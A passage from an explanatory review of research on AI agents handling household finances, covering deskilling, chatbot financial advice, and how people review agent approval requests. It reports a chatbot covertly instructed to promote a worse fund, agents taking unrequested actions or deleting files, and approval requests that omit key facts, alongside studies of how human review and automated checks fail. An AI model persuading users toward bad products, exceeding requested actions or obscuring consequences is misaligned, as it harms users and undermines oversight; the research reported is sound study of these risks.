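*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) summarises a high-school mathematics experiment by Bastani and colleagues that provides better support for this claim. Ordinary ChatGPT raised students' practice grades by 48% but lowered their grades on exams without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints raised practice grades without lowering exam grades. Because the researchers varied the tool's design, the difference doesn't depend on which students chose to ask for hints.

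Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than chat assistants do, because a person using a chat assistant has to work out what to ask. Some of their participants spent several minutes writing one question, rereading the task as they wrote. Ana gave her agent a standing instruction months ago and hasn't had to think of a question since.

Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies also showed how hard it is to stop people from using AI. In the first, 35% of the group that was supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter still did, despite explicit warnings. They then switched to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to check for AI use. Liu and colleagues asked people not to use other tools, but some may have used them anyway for their "unaided" answers.

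### When people keep some of the benefit

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, found no harm after removing the AI. They gave 1,174 Argentine adults an email from a fictional boss about a problem at a business such as a cafeteria. Participants had to find the cause in a short report and propose a solution, with or without an AI assistant. Then everyone had to work without AI to state the cause again and answer two multiple-choice questions.

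The assistant greatly improved people's replies to the email, especially among those with less education, whose scores rose by 1.24 standard deviations. On the questions they answered without AI, the less-educated people who had used it still scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't. For people with more education the difference was 0.07, which could be due to chance. Most of the benefit disappeared when the assistant was taken away, but neither group did worse than if they had never had it.

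These results probably look better than those of Liu and colleagues for two reasons. The final questions were about the problem people had just worked on, so anyone who had read the AI's answer could repeat it. Pay also depended on performance, including on the final questions, which gave people a reason to keep trying. Cruces and colleagues say they measured what carried over immediately, not whether people had gained a lasting skill. Ana might likewise be able to explain why the agent moved her savings last week but be unable to choose the next account herself.

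The researchers also compared AI users who spent more than the median time on the task with those who spent less. Among people who asked for a lot of help, both groups produced equally good replies. But without AI, the slower group scored 0.67 standard deviations higher. This is only a correlation, and people who take their time may be more conscientious in general, but it shows that the quality of assisted work can be a poor guide to what its author has understood.

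Yao describes two other studies in which some workers kept a benefit. In a call centre that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, staff who had used an AI assistant still handled chats faster during its outages than before they got it. In a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues, some patent lawyers drafted documents with AI. On a later task without it, senior lawyers who had used AI did better than senior lawyers who hadn't. Junior lawyers who had used AI did no better on average than those who hadn't, but their work was more often either good or poor.

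Autor and colleagues interpret this as AI speeding up learning for some junior lawyers and replacing it for others. If financial agents have the same effect, Ben's experience would help him learn from the agent's choices, while the agent could either speed up Clara's learning or replace it. A study that reported only the average for people like her would not show that the effect varied.

### Eight years of competitive programming

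Yao's own study covers a much longer period, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise on puzzles and compete for ratings, from 2018 to 2025. Nobody recorded who used AI, so Yao looked for signs of it in people's practice. Someone who pastes in AI-written code should solve more puzzles on the first attempt, need fewer attempts overall and make fewer quick corrections after failing. Careful programmers might show the same pattern, but before AI was available, higher-rated users showed it slightly less than lower-rated ones.

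After ChatGPT's release, users with a stronger AI-like pattern improved less. Each additional standard deviation was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, a difference equal to 6% of the average gain. There was no clear relationship among users who had competed in two elite contests that ban AI and supervise competitors in person. Among those who took up competitive programming after AI coding tools arrived and reached one of these contests, a larger shift toward the AI-like pattern was associated with slightly higher scores. They solved 0.16 more problems per standard deviation, compared with an average of 4.8 problems solved.

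Yao suggests that some people let AI do their practice for them while others use it to practise more effectively, and that the qualifying rounds of the elite contests eliminate the first group. He calls the first group's shortfall "erosion" but defines erosion as skill that fails to form, so his results apply more to people like Clara than to people like Ben.

This is considerably weaker evidence about AI than the experiments. The change in how people practised didn't coincide with ChatGPT's release and was largest on difficult puzzles, where AI would have been least useful. Competitors could also use AI in the unsupervised contests that determine Codeforces ratings. The difference between elite competitors and other users was only just statistically significant, and depends partly on which users remained active enough for Yao to include.

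### Doctors and accountants who already had the skill

Colonoscopy is a better test of skill atrophy because the doctors who perform it were already skilled when they got AI. They use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and newer systems use AI to mark suspicious spots on the screen.

In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that introduced such a system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, says that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before AI was introduced. In the following three months, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, each doctor had already done at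 least 2,000 colonoscopies, and the AI was available only on some days.

This was a before-and-after comparison, not a trial, so detection rates might have been falling anyway or might vary with the season. The patients may also have differed. If people who were more likely to have adenomas tended to come in on the days with AI, the rate on the other days would fall even if no doctor had become worse at finding them. The drop persisted after a statistical adjustment, but an adjustment can only account for recorded differences.

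Even if AI did cause the drop, three months seems a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggested that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and focused without it, which would be a drop in effort rather than skill. In a letter about the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed another explanation, that doctors shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as checking that they have seen the whole bowel lining. They recommended regular practice with the AI switched off. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had designed the study only to generate hypotheses.

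*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a later Norwegian study, found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
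|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that neither group was clearly better or worse at finding polyps on their own after working with AI than before.

The study is too small to rule out a modest decline, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. A decline as large as the one in the Polish study looks unlikely, though, because it falls outside the 95% intervals for both Norwegian groups. The comparison is rough, since the two studies counted different growths. The experienced Norwegian doctors got no measurable benefit from the AI, so they may never have come to rely on it. Another editorial, *Long-term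 learning and not deskilling*, describes a separate colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues as reassuring.

The clearest example of skill atrophy comes from accountants, whose work is also the closest to household finance. Scientific American describes a 2018 study in which Rinta-Kahila's team looked at a group of accountants who had used an automated system, without AI, for more than ten years. When they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. One group can't show how common this is. But these accountants had relied on their system for far longer than the Polish doctors had, and they were professionals who worked on accounts all day, while Ben spends a few minutes a month on his.

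### An evening without the agent

If Ana and Ben's agent stops working, they will have had much more time to forget than the people in these tests, because they will have delegated for years instead of ten minutes. But they can look things up, call the bank or ask a different chatbot, which the experimenters did not allow.

Clara would probably have the hardest time. When an agent fails, its user first has to work out what it has and hasn't done, such as whether it paid the rent before it stopped. The developers who learned Trio with AI were weakest at this kind of troubleshooting.

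Ben might struggle to get started. In the fraction experiments, people could skip a problem without penalty, but skipping a financial decision usually means leaving the money where it is. If the introductory rate on the couple's $20,000 has ended and the account now pays 1% when another would pay 3.5%, each month he delays moving the money costs them about $42. He may know how to compare the accounts and still find an evening of reading terms and conditions intolerable after years of the agent doing it in seconds. Nobody has tested whether people react this way to money decisions, though researchers could pause volunteers' agents for a few weeks and record which decisions the volunteers put off.

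## Judging financial advice from a chatbot

If the agent stopped working, Ana could describe the couple's savings to an ordinary chatbot and ask where to put them, without knowing how to compare accounts herself. If the chatbot is better at finance than she is, she may only need to know enough to ask a sensible question and judge the answer.

### A lifetime of following the advice

The best evidence for relying on a chatbot comes from a simulation. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,000 American adults to write to a chatbot, describing their finances and requesting advice on spending and investing. The descriptions averaged 43 words, and only 34% included a dollar amount.

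The researchers then simulated 1,000 lives from age 22 to 89. For each year of each life, they picked messages from a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment status, replaced the figures with the simulated person's, and sent the result to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A second model converted the reply into amounts to spend, save and invest. The simulation drew that year's pay, job changes and market returns at random, and the next year started from the person's resulting situation.

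In one example, a 22-year-old who earned $29,480 and had no savings wanted a fairly safe way to start investing. The chatbot recommended an emergency fund and a low-cost, diversified fund, and the second model converted this advice into saving $6,633 that year. That is more than a fifth of gross pay, and many people on that income would not manage it. The simulated people always followed the chatbot's advice, so the results show the value of following it but not what happens when real people receive it.

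Choukhmane and colleagues compared the results with life-cycle theory, the standard economic account of how people should save while earning and draw on their savings when their income falls. On the basics, the advice was closer to the theory than most respondents' own behaviour. A third of respondents owned no shares, while over 99% of the simulated people came to own some, mostly through diversified funds. In every age group, more than 20% of respondents had less than $10,000 in financial wealth, whereas almost everyone in the simulation had more than that by age 30.

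The advice was much worse after a shock. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half, and on the chatbot's advice so did their spending, even though they had sizeable savings. Suppose Ana and Ben spend $4,000 a month and a job loss cuts their income to $2,000. Their $20,000 in savings would cover the difference for ten months. Some caution is reasonable because nobody knows how long finding work will take, but a household that halves its spending immediately gets little use out of its emergency fund.

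The chatbot's advice also did almost nothing to rebalance portfolios, whereas real investors reverse about half of the drift that market movements cause. Choukhmane and colleagues think this is because the replies mostly covered where to put new savings. A robo-adviser that rebalances by rule doesn't have this problem. Vereckey reports in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* that the researchers have since added the newer GPT-5.6 and still report both weaknesses.

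### Differences in the question and in the answer

Choukhmane and colleagues tested whether it matters who is asking by rerunning the simulation with messages from only one group of respondents at a time. The simulated people had the same luck with jobs and markets in every run, so any difference in their wealth came from the messages and the replies.

| Messages written by | Compared with | Wealth at 60 | Amount saved | Share in risky assets |
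|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with low financial literacy | High literacy | −4.1% (about $46,000) | +1.4% | −2.4 points |
| Women | Men | −4.1% (about $60,000) | −0.5% | −3.5 points |
| People new to AI financial advice | Experienced users | −5.7% (about $100,000) | −4.3% | −0.2 points |

People with low financial literacy less often mentioned investing, and the chatbot recommended that they put less of their money into shares. This would have left them poorer, but they would also have taken less risk. People who had never asked AI for financial advice also ended up poorer, in their case because the chatbot recommended lower saving.

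A gap like this can arise because people ask different questions or because the chatbot answers the same question differently. To separate these causes for gender, the researchers took the 83% of messages that didn't mention the writer's gender and randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman". Messages written by women led to a risky-asset share 0.9 percentage points lower than those written by men, regardless of the label. The label "woman" lowered the share by another 0.5 points, regardless of who wrote the message. About two-thirds of the difference therefore came from what women and men wrote, and one-third from how the chatbot responded to the stated gender. The label's effect may reflect a reasonable guess about women's finances or a stereotype from the training data.

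The researchers did not split the literacy gap in this way. But the chatbot never saw anyone's quiz score, so the gap must have started with what people wrote.

Better questions did improve some of the advice. When the researchers replaced people's own messages with a detailed one that listed balances, income and economic assumptions, the chatbot recommended a smaller cut in spending after a job loss, but it still failed to rebalance. An agent with access to Ana's accounts could fill in the balances itself, so her skill at writing questions should matter less. She would still have to explain what she wants the money for. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025) found that tailoring advice to investors improved their decisions only when the chatbot had accurate information about their preferences.

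A 4% gap in wealth is fairly small next to the difference between having a savings buffer at 30 and having none. If the chatbot is honest and reasonably good, someone who knows little about finance can probably do well by following its advice.

### A chatbot with a fund to sell

However, an agent might give misleading advice if its maker earns commissions. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) tested whether people can resist a chatbot that promotes a bad product. Their online experiment had 3,700 participants, of whom 2,300 were investors and the rest played advisers or banks.

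Each investor received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods. They first decided how much to invest every period, then chose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary stock index. Fund A took 2 units from each purchase and 9% of the final balance. Fund B took 6 units from each purchase and 3% of the final balance.

For someone investing 100 units at a time, each purchase in Fund A is worth (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.2 units after fees, before market movements. In Fund B it is worth (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.2. The index multiplies both figures by the same amount, so Fund B pays about 2% more whether the market rises or falls. For someone investing 40 units, the charge on each purchase matters more, and Fund A is worth 34.6 units to Fund B's 33.0. The funds break even at just under 67 units. Once an investor has settled on an amount, one fund is worse in every market, so the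 choice between them doesn't depend on the investor's attitude to risk.

Some investors chose between two funds alone. Others first chatted with a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini. The researchers gave it the fees and the amount being invested, and instructed it to promote one of the funds, picked at random. They didn't tell the investors about this instruction. In a separate check with a neutral request, the model identified the better fund 99% of the time, so an inability to compare the funds doesn't explain its bad advice. A third group chatted with a human adviser who earned a commission if they chose a particular fund.

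Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better fund. The table shows the share who chose it after receiving advice.

| Adviser | Adviser promoted the better fund | Adviser promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90% | 35% |
| Ordinary person | 80% | 49% |
| Self-described financial adviser | 82% | 38% |

The neutral chatbot raised the share of good choices by almost 24 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and cut it by 29 when it promoted the worse one. Everyone could see the fees but only some people got a recommendation, so comparing the two groups can reveal automation bias. But the chatbot also argued for the fund it recommended, and a misleading argument may have persuaded people who would have ignored a recommendation alone.

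Ordinary people were less persuasive than the chatbot, whether they promoted the better fund or the worse one. The self-described financial advisers came closer to matching the chatbot, and their results were not clearly different from its results when they promoted the worse fund. Only 200 investors dealt with these advisers, so that comparison is less certain.

Investors who used the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus depending on which fund they chose. This disclosure had no detectable effect on how readily they followed the advice, compared with people who used the neutral chatbot. However, they didn't know which choice triggered the bonus or how large it was. A more specific message, such as "the bank earns £2.50 if you choose Fund A", might have worked better.

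Financial competence gave only limited protection. Investors who put in 67 units or more tended to have higher financial literacy, and 88% of them chose the better fund without advice, but only 48% did when a chatbot promoted the worse fund. The amount invested is only a rough measure of competence. Fund B was the better choice for all of these investors and had the lower management fee, so some may have picked it by a familiar rule of thumb without working out the total cost, and a chatbot could easily change a choice made that way.

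Among people who invested less, 28% chose the better fund on their own, and between 74% and 86% did when a chatbot promoted it. An honest chatbot therefore helped most where people's own judgment was worst, and a biased one did the most harm to people who would otherwise have chosen well.

People barely noticed when they received bad advice. Users of the neutral chatbot rated their satisfaction 3.75 out of 5 when it promoted the worse fund and 4.08 when it promoted the better one. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, participants even trusted an extroverted chatbot more than a conscientious one that gave better advice. Ana could learn little from her satisfaction with her agent about whether it was choosing good accounts.

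In the Bayreuth experiment, choosing the wrong fund cost someone investing all 100 units only about six pence on average, which may have made people careless. People might check more carefully before moving $20,000. But participants had only two funds to compare and could see all the fees, which is far easier than judging a real savings offer.

In the University of Georgia's *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?*, the researcher Chatterjee advises people to "trust but verify". Checking the chatbot's claim here took one subtraction and one multiplication for each fund. Most adults can do that, but they have to realise that the two fees need combining, and then bother to do the calculation when a fluent chatbot has already given them an answer.

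### When people accept advice

Some people resist advice even when it is good. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested whether people would accept an AI's advice more readily if it advised them only some of the time. They had 455 people make eight decisions about topics such as credit cards, debt and retirement. Each time, participants chose an option, usually saw the AI's recommendation, and could then change their choice.

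One group received the AI's advice on every decision, while the other received none on two of the first six. The researchers told participants that the AI would give advice when it judged its input to be beneficial, but chose at random which two decisions to leave without advice. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

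| Participants | After constant advice | After selective advice |
|---|---|---|
| Rated their own financial skill highly | 38% | 53% |
| Everyone else | 73% | 68% |

The 15-point rise among confident people is the main result, and the fall among the others could be due to chance. Confident people accepted less advice as the session went on if they received it constantly, but not if they received it selectively. The selective group also reported less mental effort, but the lower effort accounted for only about two of the 15 points.

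Confidence predicted how people responded to selective advice, but the accuracy of their first answers did not. This gives reason to doubt that knowledgeable users will keep an agent in check, because the people most inclined to overrule it are those who think they know about money, whether or not they do.

The AI in this experiment always recommended a good option, so accepting its advice could do no harm, and the experiment couldn't test whether anyone would have caught a mistake. If the AI had been promoting bad products, selective advice might have made confident people easier to mislead.

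A human reviewer can likewise make people more willing to accept advice without improving the advice. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, tested this on 130 customers at two branches of one of Germany's largest savings banks. Customers decided whether to invest €100 in each of ten real personal loans, then received advice and decided again. The AI was a program that predicted whether borrowers would repay, and customers couldn't chat with it.

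One group of customers saw the AI's recommendations, and another saw recommendations from bankers, who had consulted the AI's risk ratings before deciding what to recommend. The bankers changed some of the advice. Both sets of recommendations were right for seven of the ten loans, but customers' final decisions matched the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when a banker had been involved.

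A third group, who weren't told that the bankers had used AI, followed the bankers' recommendations about as often as the second group did. Customers therefore seem to have responded to the banker rather than to the idea that a person and a machine make a good team. The difference a banker made was clearest for riskier loans. In an online follow-up, Yang and colleagues gave everyone identical advice and again found that people followed it more when a banker was involved. They attribute this mainly to emotional trust.

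The customers benefited from that trust because most of the advice was right, and those who followed it more closely earned more. Yang and colleagues warn that the same trust could hurt people if the AI were unreliable. Ana might feel more comfortable accepting her agent's proposals if a banker approved them, even if the banker had caught none of the agent's errors.

This differs from the Bayreuth result, in which chatbots were more persuasive than people. The reason may be that the bank's AI gave only a risk rating and a recommendation, while the Bayreuth chatbot could explain its choice and answer questions. The bank's customers had also come to a branch in person, so they may have been unusually inclined to trust bankers.

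### Learning from a chatbot

People who take financial advice from a chatbot would be safer if using it also improved their own judgment. *Learning From AI‐Generated Financial Educational Content* (2026) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT wrote lessons on budgeting, debt and investing. The lessons raised people's ratings of their own financial knowledge, and those who already had higher financial literacy gained more. These gains did not consistently improve people's financial well-being, and worry remained a strong source of debt stress.

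People can feel better informed without scoring higher on a test. If the lessons raised Ana's confidence but didn't improve her judgment, she might become more willing to overrule good advice without getting better at spotting bad advice. Another concern is that the lessons most helped the people who needed them least, whereas honest advice in Bayreuth most helped the weakest decision-makers.

A chatbot's design affects whether people learn from it. *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026) reports three studies of financial misconceptions, the kind that lead people to sell in a panic or avoid shares altogether. Chatbots designed to correct a misconception could produce lasting corrections. Talking to a chatbot instructed only to discuss the misconception worked no better than reflecting on it alone, and undirected conversations could strengthen the false belief. Corrections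 also worked less well when the explanations were too basic for the reader.

An agent that Ana uses only to move money probably won't correct her misconceptions unless its maker designs it to. It would also have to pitch its explanations differently for Ben and Clara. Choukhmane suggested to Vereckey that people could start by using AI to learn about finance instead of simply following its advice.

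A trial that began in January 2026 and runs until May 2027 may show whether this works. In *The Impact of AI Integration in Personal Finance Education*, researchers randomly assign whole personal finance classes at two large public universities either to the usual curriculum or to one that adds chatbots, which guide students through budgeting, loans and retirement planning. They plan to measure students' knowledge, decision-making skills and behaviour. The students are probably about Clara's age, but they will work through financial decisions with a chatbot, while Clara leaves hers to an agent.

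## What people notice when an agent asks for approval

Ana could leave less to her agent by using a confirm-before-act design, in which the agent must get her approval before it carries out an action, such as moving money. She can then stop a bad transfer, but only if she reads the request and recognises what is wrong with it. Approving requests without examining them is called rubber-stamping.

The best data on how people handle these requests come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. It edits files and runs commands on the user's computer, where a bad command can delete months of work. Until August 2026, it asked for approval by default before doing either, so Anthropic could count how often people agreed.

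### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for a piece of work. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported a 93% approval rate and attributed it to "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop looking closely at what they are approving.

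Most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, and a careful person would approve those too, so the 97% approval rate doesn't prove rubber-stamping. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 30 of them are bad. Three very different reviewers could each approve 97% of the requests.

| Reviewer | Bad requests rejected (of 30) | Good requests rejected (of 970) | Approval rate |
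|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every bad request | 30 | 0 | 97% |
| Notices one bad request in seven | 4 | 26 | 97% |
| Rejects 3% of requests at random | 1 | 29 | 97% |

Only someone who knows which requests were bad can tell these reviewers apart. If just one request in 1,000 were bad, at least 29 of the 30 rejections would have blocked harmless actions, perhaps because the user had changed their mind about the task.

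The 39% figure needs the same caution. People may reject a plan because they would rather do the work another way, so the figure doesn't show that they are good at finding mistakes in plans. It does show that the same users who approve single actions with little scrutiny will object when the agent asks about something they have an opinion on. Ana might argue with a plan to lock up the couple's savings for two years, then approve each transfer that carries it out.

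According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off approvals entirely or clicked "don't ask again" for a command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with approvals off.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic ran a seeded-error test to see what people catch. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a coding environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the request did no damage.

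Just 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers caught only six that it missed. Even early in a session, people refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands, and that fell to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some of this decline may be because people who click quickly see more requests, so they make up a larger share of the later responses.

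The figure might be different for Ana for several reasons. Anthropic published the study to justify changing its product to rely on an automated check instead of asking users. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much damage. They were also reviewing code, not payments. Ana needs no training to find a $2,000 payment to a stranger odd, but a dangerous command can look a lot like a safe one. On the other hand, the testers were professionals and the command was clearly dangerous, while a bad savings offer can look attractive.

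Programmers describe their own habits more favourably. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about approvals. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee thought that approving each request defeated the purpose of a fast tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". These were different people from Anthropic's testers, so the results aren't directly comparable, but if only 14% of the testers read carefully enough to catch a dangerous request, it is hard to believe that half of all programmers do.

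Reading an approval request carefully doesn't help if it leaves out important information. For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), Zhong, Liao and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, such as by deleting or leaking them. They judged that the way users reviewed the agent's actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request told the user too little about what the command would do. For example, one request to run a setup script looked routine, but approving it authorised whatever code the script contained. The reports can't show how often approval requests prevent harm, because people rarely report incidents they prevented.

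A financial agent could mislead Ana in the same way without saying anything false. For example, it could ask her to approve a move to an account paying 4.5% but not mention that the rate is temporary.

Anthropic has responded by asking people for approval less often. In late October 2026, it began making the automated check the default in most Claude apps, in place of approval for each action. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live computer systems themselves. In the earlier post, Anthropic conceded that the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. The check missed 17% of a small set of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. The case for removing approvals therefore depends on few people reviewing every action that carefully.

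### How repetition wears down attention

Habituation means that people respond less to something as they encounter it repeatedly. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues explain it as a form of learning. After seeing a warning once, people unconsciously compare later ones with their memory of it. If a new warning looks the same, they rely on the memory and pay less attention to what is on the screen.

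To see how this affects behaviour, the researchers followed 102 students for three weeks. Each weekday, the students installed and rated three apps on their own phones from an app store the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, a notice listed what the app would be allowed to do. The researchers told students to reject any app that asked for one of four permissions, including charging purchases to the student's credit card. Everyone passed a quiz on these permissions before starting, and students who reviewed too many risky apps could lose their course credit.

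Students whose notices always looked the same rejected 87% of risky apps at the start and 55% at the end. They knew exactly what to look for, and it appeared in about a third of the notices. The number of requests was manageable, averaging fewer than five a day. If Ana's agent asked about each of 40 payments a month, she would see as many requests in two months as these students saw in three weeks.

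Inattention probably explains a good part of the fall. Students whose notices kept changing in appearance still rejected 76% of risky apps at the end, although the risks were no different. If students had simply learned, reasonably, that nothing bad happened when they installed a risky app, rejections would probably have fallen about as much in both groups. In a separate five-day experiment, Vance and colleagues used brain scans and eye tracking and found that people paid less attention to warnings as they were repeated.

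Attention partly recovers with rest. In the app experiment, the odds that a student would reject a risky app were about twice as high after a break of a day or more, though this result was only just statistically significant. The recovery was too small to prevent the decline over three weeks.

Ana could also be used to ignoring notifications before her agent makes its first request. *The Fog of Warnings*, which reports two field experiments and one brain-scanning experiment, found that people who get used to ordinary notifications also pay less attention to security warnings. This can happen even when they know the difference. Someone who swipes away delivery updates all day may also swipe away a request to move her savings, especially if it looks similar.

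Habituation differs from complacency, which researchers have found in simulated flight and which develops because a system is usually right. An agent that constantly asks for approval and is nearly always right would encourage both.

### Checking without finding the error

Ana might examine a request properly and still miss the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning the code passed the supplied checks but didn't do everything the task required. One program was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could have exposed this by entering a charge and an equal refund, then checking whether the balance was zero.

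Participants fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases, even though in 65 they had done some checking beyond what the study required. In 23 cases, the checking was too general to help, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In five, people produced evidence of the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

Participants were also confident when they failed, rating their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where the defect remained. Time spent was a better indicator of success. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on those where they failed, although fixing a defect also takes time. After three tasks, participants were shown how their programs had performed. They fixed 51% of the defects in the second half, compared with 28% in the first, but their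 confidence was no better an indicator of whether they had succeeded.

Programming experience did help. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, though the groups had only seven and six people. The less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident. People who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than people who rarely did. If the same is true of managing money, years of using a financial agent won't teach Clara to supervise it, and she may feel as sure of her judgment as Ben does.

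A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. When a silent defect came right after a task the agent had obviously failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When the agent completed one task correctly in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Only six people were in the second situation, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that catching the agent paying a bill twice might not keep Ben vigilant for long.

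Errors in an agent's everyday research can be just as easy to miss. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those six participants noticed.

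In the second study, participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's steps had seemed reasonable. The third tested a display designed to make errors easier to find. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 77% with the new display and 73% with the ordinary one. But when people accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. With so few participants, the size of this effect is very uncertain. Still, it is a reason to be wary when an agent shows Ana a neat list of the accounts it compared. The list could make her more comfortable with the choice without helping her see that the agent overlooked a fee.

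### Spending decisions people want to keep

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), Tang, Chen and colleagues had people supervise an agent on websites with manipulative designs, such as boxes ticked in advance. Participants were happy to let the agent fill in forms or search through settings, but they wanted to make important decisions themselves, particularly financial ones that are hard to reverse. One participant didn't want help with shopping "because it's my money".

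They also acted on this wish. When the agent asked for confirmation before something like placing an order, participants almost always examined what it was about to do. That is more encouraging than the results from Claude Code, and it fits programmers' greater willingness to reject plans. But these were short sessions with researchers watching, and the agent asked only at a few important moments.

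Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested people who didn't work in software on something closer to household tasks. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, appointments and a trip to the airport. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the user's requests and seven went beyond them. One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. Another group of 35 first set a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action, including spending money. The table shows approval rates for some of the unrequested actions when the assistant asked.

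| Unrequested action | Had to approve everything | Had chosen "ask" |
|---|---|---|
| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 (35%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 of 34 (32%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 (35%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 (88%) | 31 of 31 (100%) |

People who had to approve every action allowed 94% of the necessary ones and 40% of the unrequested ones, so they were not clicking at random. They spent about eight seconds on each request. Their job was easier than that of Claude Code's users, because they saw only 18 requests, which left little time for habituation, and more than a third of those requests went beyond the task.

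Approving an unrequested action wasn't always a mistake. Nobody was spending their own money, and some people may have thought travel insurance was a good idea. Most evidently saw no harm in a call to the airport.

The group that set rules shows that wanting to decide can differ from deciding carefully. For spending, 31 of the 35 chose "ask", which is what Tang and colleagues' participants said they wanted. When the assistant then proposed a purchase nobody had requested, most of them approved it, and they did so much more often than the people who had set no rules. Choosing to be asked may have made them feel already in control, but Yan didn't test this. The comparison is also imperfect, because Yan added some people to the rule-setting group later instead of assigning everyone at random. Participants in all groups reported a high degree of control.

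An approval request can also narrow what people think about. Tang and colleagues found that people supervising the agent paid attention mainly to whatever it had selected. One participant, whose agent had picked a product, said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Supervisors still avoided ten of the 16 kinds of manipulation more often than people using the websites alone, and did equally well on four. For example, 80% of supervisors avoided harmful default settings, compared with 33% of people working alone. But they often avoided a manipulation without spotting it, because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected.

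Ana would have the same difficulty if the agent asked to move her savings to a single account it had picked. One participant in Tang and colleagues' study wanted the agent to present its top three choices before asking for a decision.

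## Designs meant to make approval meaningful

Presenting three choices would let Ana compare them before she approves one. Other designs change the information in a request, when it arrives, or whether the agent needs her approval at all. Companies that sell agents to the public already have to make these decisions. Meta launched its agent, Muse, in the United States in September 2026, and two months later it had passed 11 million users there and in Canada, according to Ingham's *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (2026).

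### How Muse asks

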